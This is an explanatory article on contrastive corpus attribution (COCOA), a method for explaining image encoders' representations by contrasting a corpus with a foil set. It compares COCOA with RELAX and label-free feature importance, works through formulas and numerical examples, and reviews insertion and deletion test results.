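# Contrastive corpus attribution (COCOA), a method for explaining learned representations

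## The problem of explaining a model that outputs a vector

Contrastive corpus attribution, or COCOA, is a method for explaining machine-learning models that output a list of numbers instead of a labelled prediction. To understand how such a model handles a photograph, a user picks one set of examples to ask about, say pictures of dogs, and another to compare against, say pictures of cats. COCOA then scores every pixel by how much it makes the model's output resemble the outputs for the dogs and differ from those for the cats.

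*Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (Lin, Chen et al., 2022) introduced COCOA and appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023. Chris Lin and Hugh Chen, who contributed equally, wrote it with Chanwoo Kim and Su-In Lee at the University of Washington. Lee, the senior author, had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced SHAP, a widely used tool for explaining the predictions of models with labelled outputs. COCOA extends that kind of explanation to models without labelled outputs.

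### Explaining a classifier

A classifier might take an X-ray of a bone and output the probability that the image is abnormal. A doctor who sees a probability of 0.9 may want to know which part of the image led to that number. *Feature attribution* gives each input feature (for an image, each pixel) a score for how much it affects one chosen number. That chosen number is the *explanation target*, and the input being examined is the *explicand*.

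Attribution methods get their scores in one of two ways. Removal-based methods hide parts of the image and measure how the target changes. If hiding a patch of the wrist drops the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, and hiding a corner of the film leaves it at 0.9, the wrist gets a high score and the corner a low one. Gradient-based methods compute how fast the target changes as each pixel changes slightly. Both need the target to be a single number.

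A classifier with many classes outputs many numbers, so the user has to choose. The usual choice is the probability of whichever class the model predicts for the explicand. Write $f_j(x)$ for the probability that the classifier gives to class $j$ on input $x$, and $x^e$ for the explicand. The explanation target is then

$$\gamma(x) = f_c(x), \qquad c = \arg\max_j f_j(x^e).$$

The class $c$ stays fixed while $x$ varies over altered versions of the explicand. Users can also choose other quantities to explain. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of a prostate cancer model with two outputs, the probabilities of death with and without treatment. A user can explain either output, or the difference between them, which is the effect of the treatment. These choices all require the user to know beforehand what each output means.

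### Outputs without names

An *encoder* is a model, or part of one, that turns an input into a vector of numbers, the input's *representation*. Suppose an image's representation has 512 entries. A user can run feature attribution on entry 37 to map the pixels that raise or lower it, but the map explains nothing because nobody knows what entry 37 stands for.

Encoders are common because labels are scarce. In *self-supervised learning*, engineers train a network on a task that they can construct from unlabelled data, such as filling in the missing part of an image. They then keep the encoder and use its representations for something else: as input to a small classifier, for instance, or for sorting images into clusters. COCOA's authors worked with three such systems:

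- **SimCLR** learns from altered copies of images (cropped, flipped, recoloured), pulling the representations of two copies of the same image together and pushing those of different images apart.
- **SimSiam** also learns to match two altered copies of an image, but does without the pushing apart.
- **CLIP** consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that learn together from captioned images, so that a picture and a caption describing it get similar vectors.

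The layer just before an ordinary classifier's final prediction also outputs an unlabelled vector, so Lin and colleagues' method can be used on classifiers too. Standard attribution on a classifier with ten classes can explain only those ten. By explaining the representation instead, a user could collect a few images of an eleventh kind of object and get attributions for that kind too.

The standard way to evaluate an encoder without interpreting its vectors is to train a simple classifier on them and report its accuracy. Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2023) point out in *RELAX* that two encoders can reach similar accuracy while relying on different features of the image, so accuracy doesn't show which features an encoder uses.

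Another approach is to give the entries meanings. Engineers can train the model so that each entry tracks a concept named in advance, but this takes concept labels for every training example, which Lin and colleagues consider impractical in most cases. Engineers can also train for *disentangled* representations, in which each entry follows one factor of variation in the data, such as size or position, and then inspect the entries to work out which factor each one follows. This requires changing how the model learns, which may be undesirable and can't help explain a model that already exists.

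There is also some evidence that disentangling does not make entries readable. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained image models with varying amounts of pressure towards disentanglement and drew a pixel map for each entry. The maps were hard to interpret, and more pressure did not make the maps of different entries more distinct. Pariza, Pal and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Reproducibility Study of “Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models”*, confirmed this result for the original models. When they added a training penalty that favours smooth pixel maps, however, more pressure did make the maps more distinct. So single entries can become easier to read, but this required another change to training.

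### Two earlier solutions

If the entries mean nothing separately, a method can compare the whole vector with another vector. Two methods did this before COCOA, and both are *explicand-centred*, meaning that they use the explicand's original representation as the reference. Their target measures how close the representation of an altered input stays to that reference, and the important pixels are those whose removal moves the representation away from it.

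RELAX, which Wickstrøm and colleagues first posted in December 2021, measures closeness by cosine similarity. With $f$ now standing for the encoder, its explanation target is

$$\gamma(x) = \frac{f(x)^T f(x^e)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|f(x^e)\|}.$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, regardless of their lengths. Wickstrøm and colleagues chose it because earlier work suggested that the direction of a representation carries most of its meaning, because it has no settings to tune, and because many self-supervised encoders are trained using cosine similarity.

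RELAX computes pixel scores from the target by covering the image with thousands of random masks. A pixel's score is the average, over all masks, of the similarity multiplied by how visible the mask leaves that pixel. In a made-up example with two masks, one hides a dog's head and leaves the grass, and similarity falls to 0.40. The other hides the grass and leaves the head, and similarity stays at 0.95. A pixel in the head scores (0 × 0.40 + 1 × 0.95) / 2 = 0.475 and a pixel in the grass scores (1 × 0.40 + 0 × 0.95) / 2 = 0.20, so the head matters more to the representation.

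*A clinically motivated self-supervised approach for content-based image retrieval* (2022) used RELAX to examine what information a system relied on when it searched for liver CT images by comparing their representations. Standard explanation techniques need a classification or similarity score, which the encoder alone does not supply.

*Label-free feature importance*, the method of Crabbé and van der Schaar, uses the dot product without dividing by the lengths:

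$$\gamma(x) = f(x)^T f(x^e).$$

One way to explain a vector output starts from classifiers. A user who does not want to pick one class could compute attributions for every class and add them up, weighting each by the probability that the model gives that class on the explicand. Most attribution methods are linear, meaning that the attribution of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the attributions. With these methods, a single run on $\sum_j f_j(x^e) f_j(x)$ gives the same result. This sum is a dot product, and it can also be computed when the $f_j$ are entries of a representation that do not correspond to named classes. Entries that are zero for the explicand contribute nothing, and strongly active entries count for more.

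The two targets can give different results. If a change to the image doubles the length of its representation but keeps its direction, the dot product doubles and the cosine similarity stays the same. RELAX also comes with its own masking procedure, whereas label-free feature importance can be used with any linear attribution method.

As a check, Crabbé and van der Schaar hid the highest-scored features and found that the representation moved further than when they hid random ones. Two teams repeated the work in 2023. Langezaal, Belleman and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, upheld the main claims, although their curve for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, had a different shape. Pariza and colleagues, however, could not reproduce the advantage over random pixels on CIFAR-10 and found that the feature scores failed on a graph of academic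 citations. The CIFAR-10 encoder was a SimCLR model, and Crabbé and van der Schaar suggested that differences in its weights might account for the discrepancy.

### What the earlier methods leave out

Lin and colleagues have two objections to explicand-centred methods. One is that these methods can explain only what makes an input's representation what it is. A user may instead want to know why the model places a photograph near pictures of dogs, or what a rotated image still has in common with the upright original. Answering those questions requires another example as a reference, and the formulas don't include one. In an X-ray, for example, the pixels that keep the representation close to itself may show ordinary, healthy bone that fills most of the frame, while the doctor wants to know what makes the image look abnormal to the model.

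The other objection is that similarity to the original falls whenever the representation moves away, regardless of direction. If hiding a dog's ears turns the vector 30 degrees towards the region where cat pictures lie, and hiding a strip of background turns it 30 degrees towards a region where no real photograph lies, the cosine falls by the same amount in both cases. An explicand-centred method therefore treats the ears and the strip as equally important, although the user learns something about dogs and cats only from the ears.

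The limit on questions follows from the formulas. Experiments are needed to find out how often meaningless movement of the vector spoils a pixel map in practice, and this will vary with the encoder and how the method hides pixels.

### Why this rather than that

COCOA addresses the problem of direction with an idea from the study of how people explain things to each other. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton observes that many why-questions have the form "why this rather than that?" In his example, a drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years. It does not explain why India had a famine when other countries with a drought did not. The explanation for that might be the government's failure to store food. Both are real causes of the famine, but which one explains it depends on the comparison. Lipton calls the thing that did not happen the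 *foil*. On his account, a good explanation cites a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the case of the foil.

Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) introduced this work to AI researchers, using the example of an imaginary program that classifies pictures of arthropods. Spiders have eight legs and no wings. Beetles, bees and flies have six legs and differ in their wings, eyes and stingers. If someone asks why a picture shows a bee rather than a spider, the program can cite the six legs. If they ask why it shows a bee rather than a fly, the program should cite the stinger or the second pair of wings, because flies also have six legs. A full explanation of why the picture shows a bee would have to list every feature. The foil shortens the answer by limiting it to the features relevant to the person's question.

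People often ask why something happened without stating the foil. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to why Elizabeth opened the door if the alternative was leaving it shut, but a poor one if the alternative was turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well. Listeners usually work out which alternative is meant, and psychologists are still studying how. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026), participants read short stories and judged which alternative the person asking had in mind. An attribution method has no such context. Without a stated foil, the natural default is "why P rather than not P", and Miller reports Lipton's argument that answering this amounts to listing all the causes of P. Explicand-centred methods face much the same problem, because they treat every departure from the original representation as "not P".

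Some philosophers hold that all scientific explanations are contrastive, others that none genuinely are, and others that the dispute is merely about language (Shan, *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*). COCOA relies only on the weaker claim that users sometimes have a comparison in mind, and that a method that ignores it will give them a less useful answer.

Contrastive explanation was already used for models with labels. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) uses the representations inside text classifiers to find which parts of an input favour one label over another. An encoder has no labels to contrast, so Lin and colleagues use examples instead. The user supplies a *corpus*, the set of examples to ask about, and a foil to contrast it with. For the X-ray, the corpus might be a set of abnormal images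 and the foil a set of normal ones. The explanation target then measures how much more the X-ray's representation resembles those of the abnormal images than those of the normal ones, so a pixel scores highly when hiding it shifts the X-ray's representation towards those of the normal images.

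## How to compute a COCOA explanation

A COCOA explanation answers a question of the form "what makes this input resemble these examples rather than those?" The user chooses a corpus ("these examples") and a foil ("those"), computes the explanation target from their representations, and runs an ordinary attribution method on it.

### Choosing the corpus and the foil

A corpus can be a set of images, a single image or, if the encoder is CLIP, a caption. Anything that the corpus examples share will affect the explanation, even if the user didn't intend it. If every dog in the corpus stands on grass, the corpus representations will probably share something because of the grass, and grass in the explicand may score highly. The user can reduce this effect by varying the backgrounds, or by using a foil of cats on grass so that the grass contributes about equally to the corpus and foil similarities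 and mostly cancels. Using such a foil follows Lipton's rule that a good explanation cites something with no counterpart in the foil.

The explanation shows what separates dogs from cats if the foil is narrow, such as pictures of cats, and what separates dogs from images in general if the foil is broad, such as a random sample of the training images. The same photograph can therefore give different maps with different foils. For example, fur might score highly against a broad foil but close to zero against cats, which also have fur.

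Lin and colleagues varied the sizes of the corpus and the foil set. A corpus of one example can work, and the results levelled off at about 20 examples. Varying the foil set from 100 to 5,000 examples made little difference.

### The explanation target

Write $C$ for the corpus, $F$ for the foil and $s(x, y)$ for the cosine similarity between the representations of two inputs. Contrastive corpus similarity, the explanation target of COCOA, is

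$$\gamma(x) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} s(x, c) \;-\; \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{v \in F} s(x, v).$$

The first term is the average similarity to the corpus, and the second is the average similarity to the foil. A positive value means the input resembles the corpus more than the foil. Lin and colleagues define the second term as an expected value over a foil distribution, such as all the images the encoder might receive. The average over a finite foil is an estimate of that value.

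Their Proposition 3.3 puts the formula in a simpler form. Let $u(x) = f(x)/\|f(x)\|$ be the representation scaled to length 1. The cosine similarity of two inputs is the dot product of their scaled representations, and averaging the dot products with many vectors gives the same result as one dot product with the average vector. So

$$\gamma(x) = u(x)^T d, \qquad d = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} u(c) - \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{v \in F} u(v).$$

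The vector $d$, called the *contrastive direction*, does not depend on the explicand, so the user can run the encoder over the corpus and the foil once and store $d$. Scoring a new input then takes one pass through the encoder and one dot product, and no longer requires the example images. In effect, this adds a final layer with a single output to the encoder without any training.

The target is linear in the scaled representation, though not in the pixels, since the encoder in between is usually far from linear. Several useful facts follow:

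- Swapping the corpus and the foil reverses the sign of $d$, and so of every score.
- A broad foil can safely include some examples of the corpus's kind. If a tenth of the foil consists of dogs whose average representation matches the corpus's, $d$ becomes 0.9 times what it would be without them. The scores shrink by a tenth and their pattern stays the same.
- No input can score higher than the length of $d$, which differs from one corpus and foil to another. A score of 0.1 may therefore be high for one question and low for another.

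Linearity also determines what happens when a corpus mixes different kinds of examples. By Lin and colleagues' Proposition G.1, the target for a mixed corpus is the average of the targets for its parts, weighted by their sizes. With 90 dogs and 10 horses in the corpus and the same foil throughout,

$$\gamma_{\text{mixed}}(x) = 0.9\,\gamma_{\text{dogs}}(x) + 0.1\,\gamma_{\text{horses}}(x).$$

With a linear attribution method, the pixel map for a mixed corpus is the average of the maps for each group, weighted by the group's share of the corpus. A few wrongly chosen examples therefore have a limited effect. But in a corpus of dogs and horses, a pixel can score highly because it matters a great deal for dogs, even if it doesn't matter at all for horses. The map therefore doesn't isolate what the two have in common.

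The user can replace cosine similarity with the dot product, and Lin and colleagues ran experiments with both. The target is still a dot product with one fixed vector, but it now depends on the lengths of the representations. For example, a corpus image whose representation is ten times as long as the others gets ten times the weight in the average.

### A worked example

Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers, and that the explicand, a photograph, has the scaled representation (0.8, 0.6). The corpus contains two images with representations (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), which average to (0.9, 0.3). The two foil images have representations (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), which average to (0.3, 0.9). The contrastive direction is the difference, (0.6, −0.6), and the photograph scores

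$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times (-0.6) = 0.12.$$

The photograph resembles the corpus slightly more than the foil. The user hides one patch, A, and runs the encoder again, then restores A and hides another patch, B.

| Image | Scaled representation | Similarity to corpus | Similarity to foil | Contrastive corpus similarity | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.900 | 0.780 | 0.120 | 1.000 |
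| A hidden | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.780 | 0.900 | −0.120 | 0.960 |
| B hidden | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.948 | 0.540 | 0.408 | 0.936 |

Removing A lowers the score by 0.24, so A increases the resemblance to the corpus. Removing B raises the score by 0.288, so B reduces the resemblance. An explicand-centred method such as RELAX uses only the last column and would count both patches as important, B somewhat more than A.

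Adding a third number to the representation shows how COCOA handles changes unrelated to the contrast between corpus and foil. Suppose the corpus and foil images all have zero in this third place, and hiding a strip of background turns the photograph's vector 30 degrees towards the third axis. The score falls from 0.12 to 0.104. Turning the vector 30 degrees towards the foil instead would lower the score to −0.316, even though the cosine similarity to the original is 0.866 in both cases. COCOA still gives the strip some weight, because the turn shrinks the part of the vector that lies along the contrastive direction, but this is a small fraction of the weight it would give a strip whose removal turned the vector towards the foil.

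### How large a foil is enough

When the foil is a sample from a larger distribution, its average similarity will differ a little from the true one. Lin and colleagues derive a bound on the number of examples needed to keep this error small. If the representations have no negative entries, every cosine similarity lies between 0 and 1. The error then stays below $\varepsilon$, except with probability at most $\delta$, when the foil size $m$ satisfies

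$$m \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

These calculations are not from the paper. Keeping the error below 0.05 with a failure chance of at most 0.01 requires 1,060 foil examples, so the 1,500 that Lin and colleagues used are enough. If representations can have negative entries, similarities range from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, and the same guarantee requires about four times as many examples, 4,239. With 1,500 examples, the error would only be guaranteed to stay below about 0.084.

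The bound also covers only one input at a time, while an attribution method may evaluate the target on thousands of altered copies of the explicand. For the guarantee to hold for 5,000 masked copies at once, the chance of failure for each must be 5,000 times smaller. This raises the number of examples needed to about 2,764 for non-negative representations, which is more than the paper used.

An error of 0.05 is not small, since many of the contrastive corpus similarities that Lin and colleagues measured are no larger than that. The guarantee alone would allow the error from sampling foils to be as large as the quantity being explained, or larger.

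In practice the error does much less harm. Attributions depend on differences between scores, and every altered copy is compared with the same foil, so part of the error cancels in the subtraction. In the worked example, suppose sampling error moves the foil average from (0.3, 0.9) to (0.33, 0.93). The photograph's score falls from 0.12 to 0.078, but the score with A hidden also falls by 0.042, so the effect of hiding A is still 0.24. The effect of hiding B changes from 0.288 to about 0.293.

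With $m$ foil examples, the typical (root-mean-square) error in the averaged foil vector is at most $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is 0.1 for 100 examples and 0.026 for 1,500. The error in the difference between two scores is at most this error multiplied by the distance between the two scaled representations. That distance is 0.283 for the photograph and its copy without A, so the typical error in A's effect is at most 0.028 with 100 foil examples and 0.007 with 1,500, while the effect itself is 0.24. This helps explain why Lin and colleagues saw little change between 100 examples and 5,000, even though the formal bound requires more than 1,000.

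### Choosing what a hidden pixel looks like

Most encoders cannot accept an image with missing pixels, so an attribution method must replace them with pixels from a *baseline*, an image that represents the absence of information. A black image is a common choice. Lin and colleagues used a blurred copy of the explicand.

Filling removed pixels with a constant colour can introduce new evidence. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) give the example of an oval region on a plain background, which a classifier may mistake for a balloon. Blurring avoids the sharp edges but leaves some information behind, and they found that a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. The patch may then seem unimportant because the model can still infer what was there.

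Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, showed that different baselines make different assumptions about what a missing feature is, and can significantly change the interpretation. A COCOA map therefore depends on two comparisons that the user chooses. The foil is the set of other examples contrasted with the corpus, and the baseline determines what the explicand would look like without a given pixel.

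### Running an attribution method

Lin and colleagues combined their target with three existing methods. RISE needs only the encoder's outputs. Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP also need its gradients, so they require access to the model's internals.

**RISE** covers the image with random masks, as RELAX does. In Petsiuk and colleagues' version, each mask starts as a 7 × 7 grid in which every cell has an even chance of staying visible. The program enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shifts it by a random amount, which gives soft-edged masks that don't always divide the image in the same places. Masking each pixel separately would allow far more combinations than anyone could sample, and tiny scattered changes can make a model's output jump erratically. With $N$ masks $M_i$, and $x_i$ for the explicand under mask $i$, the score of pixel $p$ is

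$$\text{score}(p) = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma(x_i)\, M_i(p),$$

where $M_i(p)$ is how visible the mask leaves the pixel and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average visibility. The score is roughly the average target over the masks that keep the pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another, with one pass through the model for each. Some of their maps were still noisy, because even thousands of masks are a small sample.

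RISE scores need careful interpretation when the target can be negative, as COCOA's can, because a feature with no effect does not generally score 0. In the photograph with patches A and B, if hiding both patches gives a score of 0, the four equally likely masks score 0 (both hidden), 0.408 (only A visible), −0.12 (only B visible) and 0.12 (both visible). RISE gives each patch the average score of the two masks that leave it visible, which is 0.264 for A and 0 for B, even though B works against the corpus. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that RISE disregards the cases that leave a feature out. A pixel with no effect would score 0.102, the average over all four masks, so this is the neutral value on the RISE map, and B's score of 0 is well below it.

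**Integrated Gradients** uses gradients from many points, because the gradient at the explicand alone can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the whole reason that the output is 1. Their solution is to move in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the explicand and add up the gradients along the way:

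$$\text{score}_i = (x^e_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \gamma\big(x' + \alpha(x^e - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of the exact value.

With a blurred baseline, the factor in front of the integral, $x^e_i - x'_i$, makes the map favour edges and texture. Blurring barely changes an evenly coloured region, such as the middle of a plain white wall, so the factor is close to zero there and so are the pixels' scores, however strongly the encoder relies on the region.

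**GradientSHAP** replaces the evenly spaced steps with random sampling. Lin and colleagues used the implementation in the software library Captum, which adds random noise to the input, picks a baseline from a set, and picks a random point between the two. It computes the gradient there, multiplies it by the difference between input and baseline, and averages the results over many draws. SHAP's documentation describes the underlying idea, called expected gradients, as an extension of Integrated Gradients that approximates Shapley values, which divide credit among the players in a cooperative game. Captum recommends using more than one baseline. With a single baseline and no added noise, GradientSHAP is a random estimate of Integrated Gradients.

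Adapting these tools to COCOA takes little code. Captum accepts any modified forward function, so the user can pass one that runs the encoder, scales the output to length 1 and takes the dot product with $d$.

### Reading the map

Integrated Gradients satisfies *completeness*, which means that the pixel scores add up to the difference between the target for the explicand and the target for the baseline:

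$$\sum_i \text{score}_i = \gamma(x^e) - \gamma(x').$$

GradientSHAP approximately satisfies completeness, and RISE does not. COCOA has this property when the attribution method it uses does, and each score is then a share of the change in contrastive corpus similarity from the blurred image to the real one.

Shapley values show this in the two-patch example. The calculation starts with both patches hidden, where the score is 0, and restores them in each possible order. Restoring A raises the score by 0.408 if A comes first and by 0.24 if it comes second, an average of 0.324. For B, the changes are −0.12 and −0.288, an average of −0.204. These averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to 0.12, the photograph's score. Unlike the RISE scores, they have the right signs without adjustment.

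Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline whose output is near zero, so that the scores account for the whole output. A classifier often gives an object a probability near zero when shown a black image. In COCOA, a blurred image may not score near zero, because its representation may be closer to the corpus or to the foil. If the blurred photograph scored −0.10, the pixel scores would add up to 0.22, although the original photograph scores 0.12. The user should therefore compute the baseline's score before interpreting the sum. If the scores from Integrated Gradients do not add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend using more steps.

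The attribution map is still usable when the explicand resembles the foil more than the corpus. Suppose the corpus contains abnormal X-rays, the foil contains normal ones, and the explicand is an X-ray that scores below zero. The pixels with positive attributions are those that make its representation more like those of the abnormal X-rays, even though the rest of the image outweighs them.

A pixel can score high because it makes the representation more similar to the corpus or less similar to the foil, and a COCOA map combines the two effects. In the worked example, hiding B raises similarity to the corpus by only 0.048 but lowers similarity to the foil by 0.24, so most of B's negative score comes from its effect on similarity to the foil. With a linear attribution method, a user can separate the two effects by making one map for average similarity to the corpus and another for average similarity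 to the foil. Subtracting the second from the first gives the COCOA map.

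## How well the explanations held up in tests

Lin and colleagues tested COCOA's maps with insertion and deletion scores, which measure how a model's output changes as the pixels rated most important are added or removed. They had no correct answers to compare the maps with, because nobody knows which pixels an encoder relies on.

### How insertion and deletion scores work

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two scores together with RISE. For insertion, a program starts with a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, highest-scored first. After each step it records some quantity, such as a classifier's probability for "dog". The insertion score is the area under the curve of that quantity against the fraction of pixels restored. For deletion, the program starts with the original image and removes pixels in the same order. A good map gives the important pixels the highest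 scores, so the quantity rises early in insertion and falls early in deletion, which produces a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

Suppose a photograph of a dog divides into four equal regions, and a map ranks them in the order head, body, tail, grass. The probability of "dog" might change like this:

| Regions changed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (restoring) | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
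| Deletion (blurring) | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.29 |

The area under the curve is its average height. The fully blurred and fully restored images do not depend on the ranking, so all maps of this photograph have the same first and last values and can differ only in between.

If the map's ranking were reversed, its insertion score would be 0.29, the same as its current deletion score, because blurring the head first and restoring it last produce the same images in opposite order. This holds whenever both tests replace pixels in the same way, and Lin and colleagues used blur for both. Petsiuk and colleagues used blur for insertion but a constant colour for deletion, because classifiers can often still identify what is in a small blurred patch.

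### Three encoders and four targets

Lin and colleagues ran the tests on three encoders:

| Images | Encoder | Explicands |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs from ten classes of ImageNet, a large labelled collection | SimCLR | 250 |
| CIFAR-10 | SimSiam | 250 |
| MURA, a collection of bone X-rays labelled normal or abnormal | ResNet18, an ordinary classifier trained with labels | 50 |

The researchers ran each test five times with each of the three attribution methods. To see whether any improvement came from the corpus or from the foil, they compared four explanation targets: similarity to the explicand (RELAX's target), similarity to the explicand minus average similarity to the foil, average similarity to the corpus alone, and COCOA's full target.

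Lin and colleagues first tracked contrastive corpus similarity. COCOA did best, which they call unsurprising because this is the quantity that COCOA explains. The result confirms that the attribution methods work on the new target, but it can't show that the target is a good one.

The second quantity, *corpus majority probability*, comes from a classifier that takes the encoder's representations as input. It is the probability the classifier gives to the class it predicts most often for the corpus examples, tracked as pixels are added or removed. COCOA doesn't use this classifier, and someone inspecting an unlabelled encoder might not have one. In a test, though, the classifier provides a quantity with a known meaning.

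### Explicands from the corpus's own class

In the simpler setting, the explicand and the corpus come from the same class, so the question is something like "what makes this dog resemble other dogs, compared with images in general?" These are the insertion scores for corpus majority probability:

| Images | Attribution method | COCOA | RELAX's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | RISE | 0.456 | 0.396 |
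| CIFAR-10 | RISE | 0.663 | 0.630 |
| MURA | RISE | 0.840 | 0.704 |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated Gradients | 0.386 | 0.403 |

COCOA performed best on all three image datasets when used with RISE, by a wide margin on the X-rays and a narrow one on CIFAR-10. With Integrated Gradients, RELAX's target did slightly better on CIFAR-10.

The scores can be compared within a row but not between sets of images. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) points out that curves from different models cannot be compared directly if one model tends to give more confident probabilities than another. The 0.840 on MURA therefore does not mean that COCOA explains X-rays better than photographs.

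The two CIFAR-10 rows use the same encoder, and there the attribution method affects the score far more than the target does. Switching from RISE to Integrated Gradients lowers COCOA's score by 0.277, while switching from COCOA to RELAX's target changes it by about 0.03 at most. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, found a similar gap for an ordinary ImageNet classifier, ResNet50, where Integrated Gradients scored 0.154 on insertion and RISE scored 0.480. Integrated Gradients did better on deletion, where lower scores are better, with 0.065 against 0.125, so which attribution method a user would choose depends on the metric.

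The foil proved essential in the comparison of the four targets, since a corpus without one often did no better than RELAX's target. This is probably because representations of very different images still have a lot in common. Suppose a dog photograph has an average similarity of 0.80 to the corpus of dogs and 0.75 to images in general. Most of the 0.80 then reflects what the photograph shares with nearly any image. Hiding a patch may lower the similarity to dogs only because the result looks less like a normal photograph. Subtracting the similarity to the foil removes most of this effect and leaves the part that is specific to dogs.

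### Explicands from another class

In the harder setting, the explicand comes from a different class than the corpus, such as a normal X-ray with a corpus of abnormal ones. RELAX's target doesn't depend on the corpus, so there is little reason to expect its maps to do well here.

On MURA, the insertion score was 0.590 for COCOA and 0.330 for RELAX's target. MURA has only two classes, so a score above 0.5 means that the classifier, on average, gave the partly restored X-rays a higher probability of belonging to the corpus's class than to the explicand's own. This was true when the program restored pixels in COCOA's order, but not when it used the order from RELAX's target.

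On ImageNet, COCOA also ranked pixels better than the alternatives, but every probability stayed below 0.002, so the classifier never came close to changing its prediction. This is understandable because a photograph of a church may contain nothing that looks like a dog, whatever order its pixels appear in. Still, the improvement is too small to show much about whether a user would learn anything from the map. The practical evidence for this setting comes mainly from the X-rays, with 50 explicands and two classes.

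### Randomised weights and random pixels

A map can look convincing while depending very little on the model. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed that some attribution methods give much the same maps after the model's learned weights have been replaced with random ones. Lin and colleagues therefore computed COCOA maps from encoders with randomised weights and scored them in the same way as the real ones. On ImageNet with RISE, the results for corpus majority probability were:

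| Ranking of pixels | Insertion score |
|---|---|
| COCOA, trained encoder | 0.456 |
| COCOA, randomised encoder | 0.321 |
| Random order | 0.269 |

COCOA passes the check, since its score falls by 0.135 when the encoder's weights are random. But a map from the random encoder still beats a random ordering of pixels by 0.052, which is more than a quarter of the trained encoder's lead over the same baseline.

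The deletion scores help explain why. The randomised encoder scored 0.322 on deletion, almost exactly its insertion score. Because both tests used blur, this means that reversing the map's ranking of pixels would have given almost the same scores, so the map contains almost no information about which pixels matter. However, the map is smooth. RISE's large masks give neighbouring pixels similar scores, so these pixels appear together in patches. A few sharp patches on a blurred background can show a recognisable ear or wheel, while the same number of pixels scattered at random looks like noise. Random pixels also scored nearly the same on both tests (0.269 and 0.268), as a ranking without information should, but they scored lower than the randomised encoder because they don't form patches.

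Random pixels are therefore a weak baseline for RISE maps, and the randomised encoder is a fairer one. Smoothness is unlikely to explain the lead over RELAX's target (0.456 versus 0.396), because both used the same kind of masks.

### The classifier and COCOA are closely related

Corpus majority probability is not a fully independent test of COCOA, because it is calculated much like COCOA's own target. The classifier gives each class a score that is a weighted sum of the representation's entries, then turns the scores into probabilities. COCOA's target is also a weighted sum of those entries, after scaling the representation to length 1. The classifier's weights for "dog" have to separate dogs from other images, and COCOA's contrastive direction points from the average image to the average dog. If the two sets of weights are similar, a pixel that raises COCOA's target will usually raise the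 class probability too, which gives COCOA an advantage in this test that RELAX's target doesn't have.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much this kind of advantage can matter. They compared attribution methods on a model that sorts breast MRI scans into three classes. Some methods explain one chosen class, and others do not target a class. To remove the class information, they averaged each method's maps over all three classes. The insertion score of Grad-CAM, one of the two best methods, then fell from 0.637 to 0.528, close to the 0.505 for a random order. They concluded that part of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from having the class information rather than from being better at finding important pixels.

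COCOA is designed to use examples that the user supplies, and the test shows that a corpus and foil can convey the user's comparison without labels or a trained classifier. Having examples of the right class did not guarantee success, since the target with a corpus but no foil also had them and often did no better than RELAX's target. COCOA itself lost on CIFAR-10 with Integrated Gradients. Still, the results are better evidence that COCOA addresses a different question from RELAX than that it is more accurate on RELAX's question.

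Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that insertion and deletion usually track the probability of a single class, so they do not test whether a map distinguishes, say, a sports car from a convertible. One of their alternative scores tracks the difference between the two probabilities as the highlighted pixels are removed. This would change nothing important for MURA, because with two classes the probabilities $p$ and $1-p$ differ by $2p-1$, which rises and falls with $p$. A single probability also works fairly well for a broad foil, because the classifier computes it by comparing the class with all the others. For a narrow comparison such as dogs against cats, a score like theirs would be a better test.

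### How reliable the scores are

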